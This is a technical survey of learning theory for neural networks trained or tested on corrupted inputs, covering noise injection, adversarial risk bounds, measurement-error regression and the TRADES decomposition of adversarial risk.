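# Training neural networks on corrupted inputs: clean risk, perturbed risk and the bounds between them

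## Clean risk, noisy risk and adversarial risk

A neural network classifier learns from inputs, such as photographs, paired with their correct labels. Cameras add noise to inputs, compression discards detail, and sometimes a person alters an input on purpose to get a wrong answer. A small alteration to a photograph of a cat does not change its correct label. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how such corruption affects a network's errors, at first with random noise that engineers deliberately added to training inputs. In the early 2010s, Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes could make accurate image classifiers fail, and a second literature developed on worst-case changes.

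Both literatures compare a network's error rate on unaltered inputs with its error rate on altered ones. The mathematical question is how far apart the two rates can be, given the size of the alteration, the number of input coordinates, the number of training examples and the size of the network.

### The three risks

Let inputs x, with d coordinates, and labels y come from some probability distribution. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how badly a classifier f does on one example. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot use it, and networks train on a smoother substitute such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)). Here z = y·f(x), which is positive when the network's real-valued output has the same sign as the label, +1 or −1. Risk is expected loss over the whole distribution, and under the 0-1 loss it is simply the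 error rate. It comes in three versions:

- clean risk, R_0(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)];
- noisy risk, R_σ(f) = E[ℓ(f(x + σg), y)], where g has d independent standard normal coordinates;
- adversarial risk, R_r(f) = E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], where the maximum runs over all shifts δ of length at most r.

The last definition also needs a norm to measure the length of δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats both the norm and the radius as part of the specification, since limiting the Euclidean length of δ and limiting its largest coordinate (the max-norm) describe quite different adversaries.

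Clean risk never exceeds adversarial risk, because the adversary can choose δ = 0. Noisy risk can be lower than clean risk for a poor classifier, because noise can carry a misclassified input back across the decision boundary. This cannot happen for the best possible classifier, because adding noise to x and then classifying the result is itself a way of classifying x, and no way of classifying x can beat the best one.

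Papers define adversarial risk in different ways, which Pydi and Jog (2022) compared in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. The definition above counts a mistake whenever the output at the altered point differs from the label of the original. Under this definition, even the best possible classifier may have positive adversarial risk, and the risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least 2r apart. Other definitions count changes of prediction, or compare the output with the true label at the altered point. Under these, the risk can be zero even if the classes are not separated. Pydi and Jog also found that the expectation can be undefined for some decision regions, but that in d-dimensional Euclidean space it is defined for every Lebesgue measurable region.

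### The sample, the network and the training rule

A learner sees only a training sample of n independent examples from the distribution. The average loss over that sample is the empirical risk, and training means making it small. The minimized empirical risk tends to underestimate the predictor's true risk. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) give a short proof that the lowest empirical risk in a class of predictors is on average no higher than the lowest true risk, which is in turn no higher than the true risk of the predictor that minimizes empirical risk. Theorists therefore tend to state results as excess risk, the risk above that of the best possible predictor or of the best in a stated class.

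Much of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. In the version that Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse, the output is

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ a_s · max(0, w_s·x), summed over the neurons s = 1, …, m.

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The outer weights a_s are random signs, +1 or −1, that stay fixed. The inner weight vectors w_s start as standard normal vectors and are trained by stochastic gradient descent. Each update computes the gradient of the loss on one example and moves the inner weights a small step η in the opposite direction. The gradient depends on the input, so corrupting the input also changes the update.

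### Where the corruption enters

When only the training inputs are corrupted and the test inputs are clean, the quantity of interest is the clean risk R_0 of the network trained on the altered data. This setting covers both deliberate noise injection and poisoning. In the work of Wang and colleagues, the adversary knows the whole clean sample and has unlimited computing power, but cannot see the random choices made by the training algorithm. It replaces each input x_i by x_i + δ_i and leaves the label unchanged. They measure the attack both by the size of the largest shift and by the total size of all the shifts, and the two budgets lead to different theorems.

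In the reverse case, the network is trained on clean inputs and tested on corrupted ones, so the relevant risk is R_σ or R_r. For example, *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, in its model of the data, perturbing inputs along one fixed direction, with the sign set by the label, pushes the accuracy of a cleanly trained network towards zero as the dimension grows.

Finally, both training and test inputs may be corrupted. Adversarial training fits the network to inputs perturbed at every step to raise its loss as much as possible, with the aim of low risk on test inputs perturbed in the same way. Results from one of these settings do not always hold in another. Zhao points out that adversarial training may make a classifier stable around each test input without revealing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted in the training data.

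### The Lipschitz coupling bound

The simplest relation between clean and corrupted risk needs no theory of networks. Pair each clean input x with its corrupted copy x′, and give both the same label. Such a pairing of two random objects on one probability space is a coupling. Suppose that the loss, as a function of the input, changes by at most L per unit of distance; L is its Lipschitz constant. Then the losses of x and x′ differ by at most L‖x − x′‖ in every pair, and averaging over pairs gives

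|clean risk − corrupted risk| ≤ L · E‖x − x′‖.

For an adversary of radius r, this means R_r − R_0 ≤ L·r. Gaussian noise has mean length at most σ√d, so |R_σ − R_0| ≤ L·σ·√d.

The bound now depends on L, and the easy estimates of L are poor. The logistic loss has slope at most 1, so for the two-layer network above, L is at most the Lipschitz constant of f. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the two layers shows that this is at most the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is about √m + √d at initialisation. At a typical input, however, the gradient of f has length about √(d/2), whatever the width. With d = 1,000 inputs and m = 100,000 neurons, the estimate is near 350 and the typical slope near 22. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces the product with a verified upper bound, computed by propagating ranges of values through the layers, and uses it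 to derive a guarantee on risk.

Often clean and corrupted inputs have no natural pairing, and we have only a clean distribution P and a corrupted distribution Q. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest mean distance between paired points over all couplings of P and Q. Using the best coupling in the argument above shows that the two risks differ by at most L·W₁(P, Q). Kuhn and colleagues derive the same bound from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which states that W₁ equals the largest difference in expectation over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. The bound therefore can't be improved using only L and W₁. It also holds for the lowest risk attainable in a class, provided every loss in the class has the same constant L.

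It follows that the predictor with the lowest risk under P has excess risk of at most 2L·W₁(P, Q) under Q. One L·W₁(P, Q) term bounds the change in that predictor's risk between P and Q, and the other bounds the change for the best predictor under Q. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) extends this bound to a predictor fitted to a finite sample, which adds a sampling error twice. The proof covers only a finite set of candidate predictors.

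Treating sampling as another corruption and bounding its error through W₁ works poorly in high dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for a distribution on a bounded region, the W₁ distance between the sample and its source can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the distance in 1,000 dimensions would take 2^1000 times as many examples.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) describes global Lipschitz bounds as often conservative, though tight for linear predictors. This tightness concerns the worst distribution within a given W₁ distance. With the logistic loss, that distribution moves a tiny amount of probability very far, to where the loss is steepest. An adversary who can move each input only a small distance cannot do this.

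### Why the bound fails for the 0-1 loss

The 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. If an input lies a millionth of a unit on the correct side of the decision boundary and its perturbed copy lies a millionth on the wrong side, the two are only two millionths apart, but the loss rises from 0 to 1. If all inputs lie that close to the boundary, a negligible shift can raise the error rate from 0 to 100%.

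A version of the bound still holds when the inputs are far enough from the decision boundary. Chu replaces the line L·t with the lowest concave curve that lies above the largest rise in loss within distance t of any training input. For the 0-1 loss, suppose every correctly classified training input is at least t* from the boundary. The curve is then t/t* until it reaches 1, and a mean shift of ε raises the error by at most ε/t*. A single correctly classified input very near the boundary makes t* small and the bound too loose to help. A more useful quantity is the boundary mass B_r, the probability that an input lies within r of a point where the prediction changes.

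A different kind of coupling handles the jump by counting how often the paired examples differ, not how far apart they are. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) uses one for label noise. The examples in each pair have the same input, and their labels differ with probability at most η, so the error rates differ by at most η. With corrupted inputs, this approach is useful when most inputs are unchanged, but not when all of them have moved slightly.

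### Two Gaussian classes

A model that can be solved exactly shows how far these bounds are from the true values. Inputs with label +1 follow a normal distribution with mean μ, and inputs with label −1 follow one with mean −μ, both with unit variance in every coordinate. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) describes such mixtures as the main setting of earlier theory on robust classification. Let the classes be equally frequent and μ have length 2. The best classifier on clean inputs is then linear, as *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) states. It outputs the sign of x·μ.

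The classifier's output depends only on the position of x along μ. This position, measured towards the correct side, is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 1, and the classifier errs when it is negative. The clean error is therefore Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Under a worst-case Euclidean shift of 0.5, the adversary moves every input straight towards the boundary, so the mean position drops to 1.5 and the error rises to Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%. No other classifier would do better, for a reason given in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020). The adversary can shift a whole class by one fixed vector, so any classifier's adversarial error is at least its ordinary error on the two classes with their means shortened to length 1.5. That ordinary error is never below Φ(−1.5).

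**A random shift of 0.5.** In 1,000 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to μ. The shift moves the input along μ by about 0.5/√1000 = 0.016, and the error stays at about 2.3%. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.88 per coordinate, and hence a typical length of 28, to do the damage that the adversary does with 0.5. (*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) relates the two kinds of robustness for linear classifiers in general.)

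A worst-case shift of 0.05 in every coordinate can greatly increase the error, even though each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Zhao gives a formula showing that a max-norm shift of size ε can change a linear score w·x by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If μ spreads evenly over 1,000 coordinates, the unit vector along μ has weights of 1/√1000 each, which sum to 31.6. The mean position then falls by 1.58, from 2 to 0.42, and the error is Φ(−0.42), about 34%. If all of μ lay in a single coordinate, the same shift would raise the error only to Φ(−1.95) = 2.6%.

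We can apply the Lipschitz bound here by replacing the 0-1 loss with a ramp that falls from 1 at the boundary to 0 one unit inside the correct region, so that L = 1. For a shift of length 0.5, the bound on the increase in risk is then 0.5. The ramp loss actually rises by 0.09 for the worst-case shift and by almost nothing for the random one. The bound is the same for both because it depends on the shift's length but not its direction.

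Whether the budget limits each input's shift or only the average shift matters just as much. Suppose the adversary may shift inputs by 0.5 on average. It raises the error most by leaving alone every input that is already misclassified or far from the boundary, and moving the rest just across it. The error is then about 44%, compared with 6.7% when no input may move more than 0.5. The per-input limit corresponds to the Wasserstein-∞ distance. Pydi and Jog recall that this distance is at most r exactly when some coupling of the two distributions moves no point further than r.

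### Other couplings

The couplings so far have paired a clean input with its corrupted copy, whereas Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, pair inputs from one class with inputs from the other. If two inputs from different classes lie within 2r of each other, an adversary can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier must get one wrong. For equally frequent classes, the lowest possible adversarial error is half the largest fraction of inputs that a coupling can pair within 2r. In the Gaussian example with r = 0.5, that fraction is 13.4%, which gives 6.7% again. At r = 2, a coupling can pair every input this way, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 50%.

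Work on training compares the gradient at a clean input with the gradient at its perturbed copy, using the same weights. Wang and colleagues bound the difference for a linear predictor. If the weights have length at most A, the inputs have length at most b, and the loss has slope at most λ, which changes at a rate of at most α, the two gradients differ by at most (αAb + λ)‖δ‖, where δ is the perturbation. Two training runs can also be compared, one on clean inputs and the other on corrupted ones, with the same starting weights and order of examples. The difference between the resulting networks depends on how the gradient errors add up over the training steps.

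## Random noise in the training inputs, from the 1990s to the first bound for networks

Engineers who added noise to training inputs around 1990 were trying to prevent overfitting. A network with many weights and few examples tends to fit the random details of its training sample. If each example is shifted by new random noise every time it is used, the network cannot easily fit any single point exactly. Sietsma and Dow found in 1991 that networks trained this way could do better on new data.

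Matsuoka argued formally in 1992 that noise in the inputs has the same effect as making the network less sensitive to them. His calculation contained an error, which Grandvalet and Canu (1995) corrected in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*. Bishop located the error in the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). With those terms corrected, the expansion relates noisy risk to clean risk for any smooth function.

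### Bishop's expansion

Take the squared loss, (f(x) − y)², and the noisy input x + σg from the definition of noisy risk. For small σ,

f(x + σg) ≈ f(x) + σ g·∇f(x) + ½σ² gᵀH(x)g,

where ∇f is the vector of first derivatives of f and H the matrix of second derivatives. Now subtract y, square, and average over g. The term linear in g averages to zero. The square of σ g·∇f averages to σ²‖∇f‖², because the coordinates of g are independent with variance 1. The product of the residual f(x) − y with the second-order term averages to σ²(f(x) − y)Δf(x), where the Laplacian Δf is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Terms in σ³ cancel by symmetry, which leaves

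R_σ(f) = R_0(f) + σ² · E[‖∇f(x)‖² + (f(x) − y)·Δf(x)] + O(σ⁴).

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the Laplacian term. The expansion does not produce it, and his conclusions do not depend on it.)

The first term in the bracket penalises steep functions, as Matsuoka had thought. The second can be positive or negative. Suppose f(x) = x² and one example has x = 1 and y = 5. The residual is −4, and the first and second derivatives are both 2, so the bracket is 4 − 8 = −4. Small noise lowers the expected loss on this example, from 16 to 16 − 4σ² + 3σ⁴, because it raises the average output towards the label. Bishop points out that a penalty of this kind has no lower bound, so an algorithm that minimised it directly could decrease it without limit.

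### When the residual term drops out

At the minimum of the noisy risk, the second term disappears to order σ². Averaging the residual over the labels at a fixed x gives f(x) − E[y | x]. The function E[y | x] minimises the clean risk, and the minimiser of the noisy risk differs from it by an amount of order σ², so the averaged residual is also of order σ². The second term multiplies this by another factor of σ², which makes it of order σ⁴. Individual residuals can be large, as long as they average out at each x.

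Minimising R_0(f) + σ²·E‖∇f(x)‖² on clean inputs therefore gives the same function, to this order, as training with noise. This penalty on derivatives is a form of Tikhonov regularisation. Bishop gives a third way to obtain the same network, by training without noise and then computing a single correction to the weights.

His argument also works for the logistic loss. Let a(x) be the network's real-valued output and p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) the probability it assigns to the label +1. The penalty becomes ½σ²·E[p(1 − p)·‖∇a(x)‖²]. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at ¼, on the decision boundary and close to zero where p is near 0 or 1, so the noise mainly flattens a(x) near the boundary.

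The equivalence concerns only the minimum, and it assumes plentiful data and a network flexible enough to represent E[y | x]. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) makes the more cautious claim that the penalties from input noise are related to the standard ones but distinct from them. The paper also reports that noise in the inputs improved performance on new data in both a regression and a classification problem, while noise in the weights did so only in classification. Weak noise in the network's outputs adds a constant to the objective and so cannot help.

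Recent papers give two further reasons for dropping the residual term. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) notes that it vanishes when the network fits every training label exactly, since all residuals are then zero. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) observes that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The second reason holds for a finite set of training points and very small noise, but it fails for the risk over a continuous distribution. Inputs within about σ of a kink make up a fraction of the distribution proportional to σ, and noise shifts the average output at each of them by an amount proportional to σ. Together they contribute a term of order σ², the same order as the gradient penalty.

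For a linear predictor f(x) = w·x there are no kinks and no second derivatives, and the expansion is exact at any noise level:

E[(w·x + σ w·g − y)²] = E[(w·x − y)²] + σ²‖w‖².

The right-hand side is the objective of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the squared loss. The same identity holds on a sample of n examples if training averages over infinitely many noise draws. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) obtains a weighted ridge penalty for a random feature model trained on many noisy copies of the data. In this model, the network's hidden layer stays at its random starting weights.

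### Noise on a finite sample

Bishop worked in the limit of large data sets. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, had already found the exact answer for a finite sample, without any Taylor expansion. If training adds noise with density k to the inputs x_1, …, x_n, the function that minimises the expected squared loss is

f(x) = Σ k(x − x_i)·y_i / Σ k(x − x_i).

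This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the training labels in which nearby examples count most. As Gaussian noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training input, and f becomes a step function that copies the nearest label. So tiny noise does not make a network of unlimited capacity smooth between its training points. If a trained network is smooth there, the cause must be its architecture or the training rule.

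The Taylor expansion is thus reliable only for functions that bend little over the distances that the noise covers. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, made this precise by noting that averaging a function over Gaussian noise has the same effect as letting heat diffuse through it for a time proportional to σ². The quality of the Taylor approximation then depends on how smooth the network is globally. They suggested combining noise with an explicit smoothness penalty. (The same averaging later became the basis of robustness certificates.)

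Koistinen and Holmstrom also ran small experiments. When they trained a network on 40 noisy points from a sine curve, adding noise to both the inputs and the labels cut its mean squared error from 0.0218 to 0.0104. With 80 points, the error fell from 0.0076 to 0.0053. They admit that they had picked a favourable noise level and sample size for this test, and the kernel formula on its own did better than the network trained with added noise, with an error of about 0.004 at 40 points. In a two-class problem with four input coordinates and 44 examples, adding noise to the inputs lowered the error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%. The best possible classifier for that problem has an error rate of 11.6%.

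### Deep networks and noise in the weights

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the expansion to a network that receives noise at the input and at every hidden layer. The penalty is

½ · Σ σ_k² · E[Tr(J_kᵀ H_L J_k)], summed over the layers k,

where J_k is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the values in layer k, and H_L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The input layer, k = 0, contributes Bishop's gradient penalty. The penalty weighs most heavily on functions with high-frequency components, which oscillate rapidly as the input changes.

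The remainder contains all the other terms, including Bishop's residual term, which is of the same order in σ as the penalty. The expansion alone therefore does not guarantee that the remainder is small, so Camuto and colleagues measured it. In 250 random initialisations of six-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer, the penalty exceeded the remainder on every batch, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with the penalty and networks trained with noise had similar test losses throughout training.

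Unlike zero-mean noise, impulse noise generally leaves a first-order term in the expansion. It sets random pixels to extreme values, so the average change at a given pixel is generally not zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) finds a term proportional to the noise level and the gradient of the loss, plus a curvature term. The first-order term can be positive or negative, and the paper uses an upper bound to treat it as a penalty.

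Noise can also go into the weights. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) derives explicit penalties from small random weight perturbations, applied independently to each layer. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, connect this kind of noise to corrupted inputs. A neuron computes w·x. If the input shifts by δ, and no coordinate of x is zero, multiplying each weight w_j by 1 + δ_j/x_j has exactly the same effect on the neuron as the shift. Their theorem carries this over to the loss of a whole feedforward network. For a corruption g that moves no input further than some fixed distance, there are a set of weight multipliers ξ and a constant C such that

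training loss on corrupted inputs ≤ training loss on clean inputs with weights ω∘ξ + (C/2)·‖ω‖²,

where ω stands for all the weights and ∘ for multiplication entry by entry.

The multipliers depend on the corruption, and the theorem gives no numerical value for C. It also assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz, which rules out ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at every kink. Trinh and colleagues then train with random multipliers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. To conclude that this makes networks robust to real corruptions, they must also assume that resistance to easily simulated perturbations transfers to others.

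Their 2024 experiments gave that assumption some support. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with random multipliers had an error of 58.6% on a standard set of corrupted images, against 61.7% with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Errors on clean images were almost equal, at 23.8% and 23.6%. In smaller experiments, training directly on one type of corruption reduced the error on that type but sometimes raised it on clean images or other corruptions.

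### Noise the learner did not choose

In all these methods the learner has the clean inputs and adds the noise. A thermometer with random error, by contrast, gives the learner only x′ = x + u, where x is the true temperature and u is the error. With more data, a network trained by least squares gets closer to E[y | x′], the best prediction from the noisy reading, instead of E[y | x].

Suppose that x has mean 0 and variance 1, the error u is independent of x with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and y = 2x exactly. A predictor with slope b has expected squared loss

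E[(b(x + u) − 2x)²] = (b − 2)² + 0.25·b²,

which is the ridge objective with σ² = 0.25. Its minimum is at b = 2/1.25 = 1.6. On clean test inputs, this slope has an excess error of (2 − 1.6)² = 0.16, however many examples the learner had.

Yet 1.6 is the best slope if the test inputs carry the same noise. Its expected squared error on those inputs is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the true slope of 2. The smaller slope is therefore better for a forecaster who will always read the same faulty thermometer. The true slope is better for someone who wants the physical relationship or will later buy a better thermometer.

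Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation bias. Ting (2026) studies it in neural networks in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, following a 2025 paper on linear regression. For a linear relationship, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by 1/(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the input error divided by that of the true inputs. In the example, s is 0.5 and the factor is 0.8. The slope is 1% too small at s = 0.1 and 50% too small at s = 1.

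Ting trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 1,000 noisy examples of y = 2x. At every noise level, its predictions shrank by the same factor as those of linear regression. Penalising large weights made no difference. A network that can fit almost any function still fits E[y | x′], because that function minimises the expected squared loss.

Noise also flattens curved relationships, especially those that oscillate quickly. If x and u are normal with the variances above, then x given x′ is normal with mean 0.8x′ and variance 0.2. A learner trained to predict y = sin(kx) from x′ therefore learns e^(−0.1k²)·sin(0.8k·x′). The wave keeps 90% of its height at k = 1, about 8% at k = 5, and less than a hundredth of one per cent at k = 10.

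### Undoing the blur

If the learner knows the distribution of the errors, the classical remedy is deconvolution. The density of x′ is the density of x blurred by the density of u. A Fourier transform turns this blurring into multiplication, so dividing by the transform of u's density undoes it. *Measurement error models* (Hu, Ke and Liu, 2020) describes how Fan and Truong combined deconvolution with kernel regression in 1993.

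Under Gaussian noise the method learns very slowly. The transform of the noise at frequency k is e^(−σ²k²/2), so dividing by it multiplies the sampling error, which is around 1/√n, by e^(σ²k²/2). Beyond k ≈ √(ln n)/σ, the sampling error exceeds the signal. With σ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this limit is about k = 6, and doubling the limit takes 10^16 examples. For a function with s bounded derivatives, the error falls only like (ln n)^(−s/2).

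Hu and colleagues replace the kernel method with three neural networks, which model the regression function, the distribution of the true inputs, and the distribution of each true input given its noisy version and label. They too assume that the learner knows the error distribution. They do not prove a rate. Their evidence comes from simulations, in which their method did as well as or better than the best classical one in "nearly all settings". Hu, Ke and Liu (2022) weaken this to "many settings" in the abstract of the published version. The networks also extend easily to several input coordinates, where many classical methods are hard to apply.

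Ting's correction estimates every true input together with the network's weights. Training adjusts the estimates to keep them close to the noisy readings while letting the network predict the labels well, and the assumed sizes of the input and label errors determine how much each criterion counts. The correction works best when the input error is below roughly half the spread of the true inputs.

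If the errors are small, the learner can make weaker assumptions about them. Evdokimov and Zeleneev (2024), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Non-Classical Errors-in-Variables*, allow the errors to depend on the true input. They recover the regression function using a small-error approximation and an instrumental variable, an additional measurement that carries information about the true input.

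### Kohler and Mehnert's theorem

In *Analysis of the rate of convergence of least squares neural network regression*, Kohler and Mehnert (2009) assume almost nothing about the input errors except that they are small on average. The errors may have a non-zero mean, differ in distribution from example to example, and depend on one another. Without further information the learner cannot remove such errors, so Kohler and Mehnert fit a network as if the inputs were clean and bound the resulting loss of accuracy.

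Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = c_0 + Σ c_s · φ(a_s·x + b_s), with φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Every inner weight vector a_s must have length at most α_n, and the absolute values of the outer weights c_s must sum to at most β_n. Since φ has slope at most 1, every such network has a Lipschitz constant of at most α_n·β_n. The limit β_n grows like ln n. The learner uses least squares to fit one network of each width m to the first half of the sample, then uses the second half to choose among them. Both halves contain corrupted inputs.

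Let f*(x) = E[y | x] be the best predictor on clean inputs. The theorem assumes that f* is bounded and that the labels have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Write ε_n for the expected mean input error, the average of E‖x_i′ − x_i‖ over the sample. Then the expected excess clean risk of the chosen network is at most

c · ( α_n·(ln n)²·ε_n + min over m of [ m·(ln n)⁵/n + A_m ] ).

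Here c is a constant, and A_m is the smallest excess clean risk of any network in the class with m neurons. The input errors add only the first term. The part with the minimum is the usual bound for clean data, which balances the error from estimating many weights against the error from the poor fit of a small network.

**How the proof swaps clean and corrupted inputs.** Fix a width, and let f̂ be the network with the lowest average loss on the corrupted training inputs. Apart from small corrections for very large labels, the proof has five steps:

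1. The excess clean risk of f̂ is at most twice its excess average loss on the clean training inputs, plus a term of order m·(ln n)⁵/n.
2. Replace the clean inputs by the corrupted ones in the average loss of f̂.
3. On the corrupted inputs, f̂ has an average loss no higher than that of any other network f in the class.
4. Replace the corrupted inputs by the clean ones in the average loss of f.
5. Choose f as the network in the class with the lowest clean risk, which brings in A_m.

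Steps 2 and 4 are the swaps, and each is an application of the Lipschitz coupling bound to the sample. Take a label t between −β_n and β_n, and let p and q be a network's outputs at a clean input and its corrupted copy. Then

(p − t)² − (q − t)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2t).

In absolute value, the first factor is at most α_n·β_n·‖x − x′‖ by the Lipschitz property, and the second is at most 4β_n because outputs and labels both lie between −β_n and β_n. Swapping the inputs therefore changes the average loss over the sample by at most 4α_n·β_n² times the mean input error. Since β_n grows like ln n, this gives the factor α_n·(ln n)².

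The errors can be arbitrary because the statistical argument in step 1 uses only the clean examples, which are independent, and the swaps treat each pair separately. But the choice of width requires the corrupted first half of the sample to be independent of the clean second half. An adversary who sees the whole sample before altering it, like the one Wang and colleagues consider, can break this independence. If the learner fixes the width in advance and trains on all the data, this requirement no longer applies.

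### The rate, and what it requires

To turn the bound into a rate, Kohler and Mehnert need to know how well small networks approximate f*. They assume that the inputs lie within a fixed distance r of the origin and that the Fourier transform of f*, weighted by frequency, has a total size of at most C. By a theorem of Barron from 1993, some network in the class then has an excess clean risk of at most

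8C²r² · ( 1/m + (1 + 2 ln α_n)²/α_n² ).

A larger α_n improves the approximation but makes the network more sensitive to input errors. Kohler and Mehnert set α_n proportional to n^(1/4), so that the last term is of order (ln n)²/√n. The input errors contribute no more than this if ε_n is at most of order n^(−3/4), since n^(1/4)·n^(−3/4) = n^(−1/2). With the width near √n/(ln n)^2.5, the whole bound is of order (ln n)^2.5/√n. The earlier theory gave the same rate for clean data, up to logarithmic factors.

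At n = 10,000, the condition limits the mean input error to 0.001, before constants. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so with 1,000 coordinates σ could be no more than about 0.00003. The limit also tightens as the sample grows, but a real instrument's error doesn't shrink with repeated use. For a fixed mean error ε, setting α_n near ε^(−1/3) gives a bound of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms, once n is large. This choice requires knowing ε, and Kohler and Mehnert leave open how to choose α_n from the data.

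The logarithmic factor matters at ordinary sample sizes. At n = 10,000, (ln n)^2.5/√n is about 2.6, and it falls below 0.15 only near 100 million examples. The network width used in the proof, rounded up, is one neuron at 10,000 examples and seven at 100 million. The corollary therefore describes how the error falls as the sample size grows very large, for networks far smaller than those in use.

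Kohler and Mehnert's bound is also very pessimistic for independent noise with mean zero. In the thermometer example with noise of standard deviation σ, the excess clean error is 4σ⁴/(1 + σ²)². At σ = 0.1 this is 0.0004, although the mean input error is 0.08. Bishop's expansion also gives an excess of order σ⁴ for smooth functions, because noise shifts the minimiser by an amount of order σ² and the loss squares that shift. At a fixed α_n, the bound grows in proportion to σ because it also covers biased and dependent errors.

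The exponent of the rate does not depend on the dimension d, but d still affects the result through the class of functions. C can grow exponentially with d for some functions, and r grows like √d if every coordinate has a fixed range. The constants also depend on d, because each neuron has d inner weights.

Step 3 of the proof requires the network that exactly minimises the average loss on the corrupted inputs. If training stops at a network whose loss is τ above the minimum, the bound for a fixed width grows by 2τ. The loss is not convex in the weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent makes τ small.

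## Splitting adversarial risk into ordinary error and error near the decision boundary

Kohler and Mehnert's swap of clean and corrupted inputs does not work for the 0-1 loss, where the damage from an attack depends on how many inputs lie near the decision boundary. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) wrote adversarial risk as the exact sum of ordinary error and error near the boundary, then based a training method, TRADES, on this formula.

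Under the 0-1 loss, an adversary of radius r succeeds on an input x in one of two ways. The classifier may already be wrong at x, in which case the adversary need not move it. Or the classifier is right at x but gives a different answer somewhere within r. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

R_r(f) = R_0(f) + P(f is correct at x, and its prediction changes within r of x).

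The last term is the boundary error. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with r = 0.5, the clean error was 2.3% and the adversarial error 6.7%, so the boundary error is 4.4%.

The formula holds for every classifier and every distribution, but reducing one term can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues take inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with labels that alternate in stripes of width r. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its adversarial error is 100% because a permitted perturbation can move every input into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers +1 has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its adversarial error is 50%.

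### A bound that gradient descent can lower

Gradient methods cannot minimise the 0-1 loss, so Zhang and colleagues bound each term of the formula from above using a surrogate loss φ(z), with z = y·f(x) as before.

For the clean term they use an existing theory of calibrated losses. A loss is calibrated if, wherever one label is more likely than the other, siding with the less likely label costs strictly more expected loss than the best prediction does. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) and the logistic loss both qualify. Let R_φ(f) be the expected surrogate loss, R_φ* its lowest possible value, and R_0* the clean risk of the best possible classifier. For every calibrated loss there is an increasing function ψ such that

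R_0(f) − R_0* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R_φ*).

The strength of this guarantee depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so a surrogate excess of 0.01 allows at most one percentage point of excess clean error. For the logistic loss with logarithms to base 2, ψ(θ) is about 0.72·θ² near zero, so the same surrogate excess allows up to about 12 points.

The boundary term needs only a short argument. If the prediction changes at some x′ within r of x, then f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative. A decreasing loss with φ(0) ≥ 1 is at least 1 there, and it stays so if we divide the product by any positive number λ. The boundary error is therefore at most the average of the largest such loss within the radius, and

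R_r(f) − R_0* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R_φ*) + E[max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)].

Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this form holds for all distributions, because for any gap between 0 and 1, some distribution, classifier and λ bring the two sides arbitrarily close together. The bound may still be loose for a particular distribution. They checked it on a network that told handwritten 1s from 3s, and describe the differences between the two sides as very small. These were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, but the adversarial error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the adversarial error.

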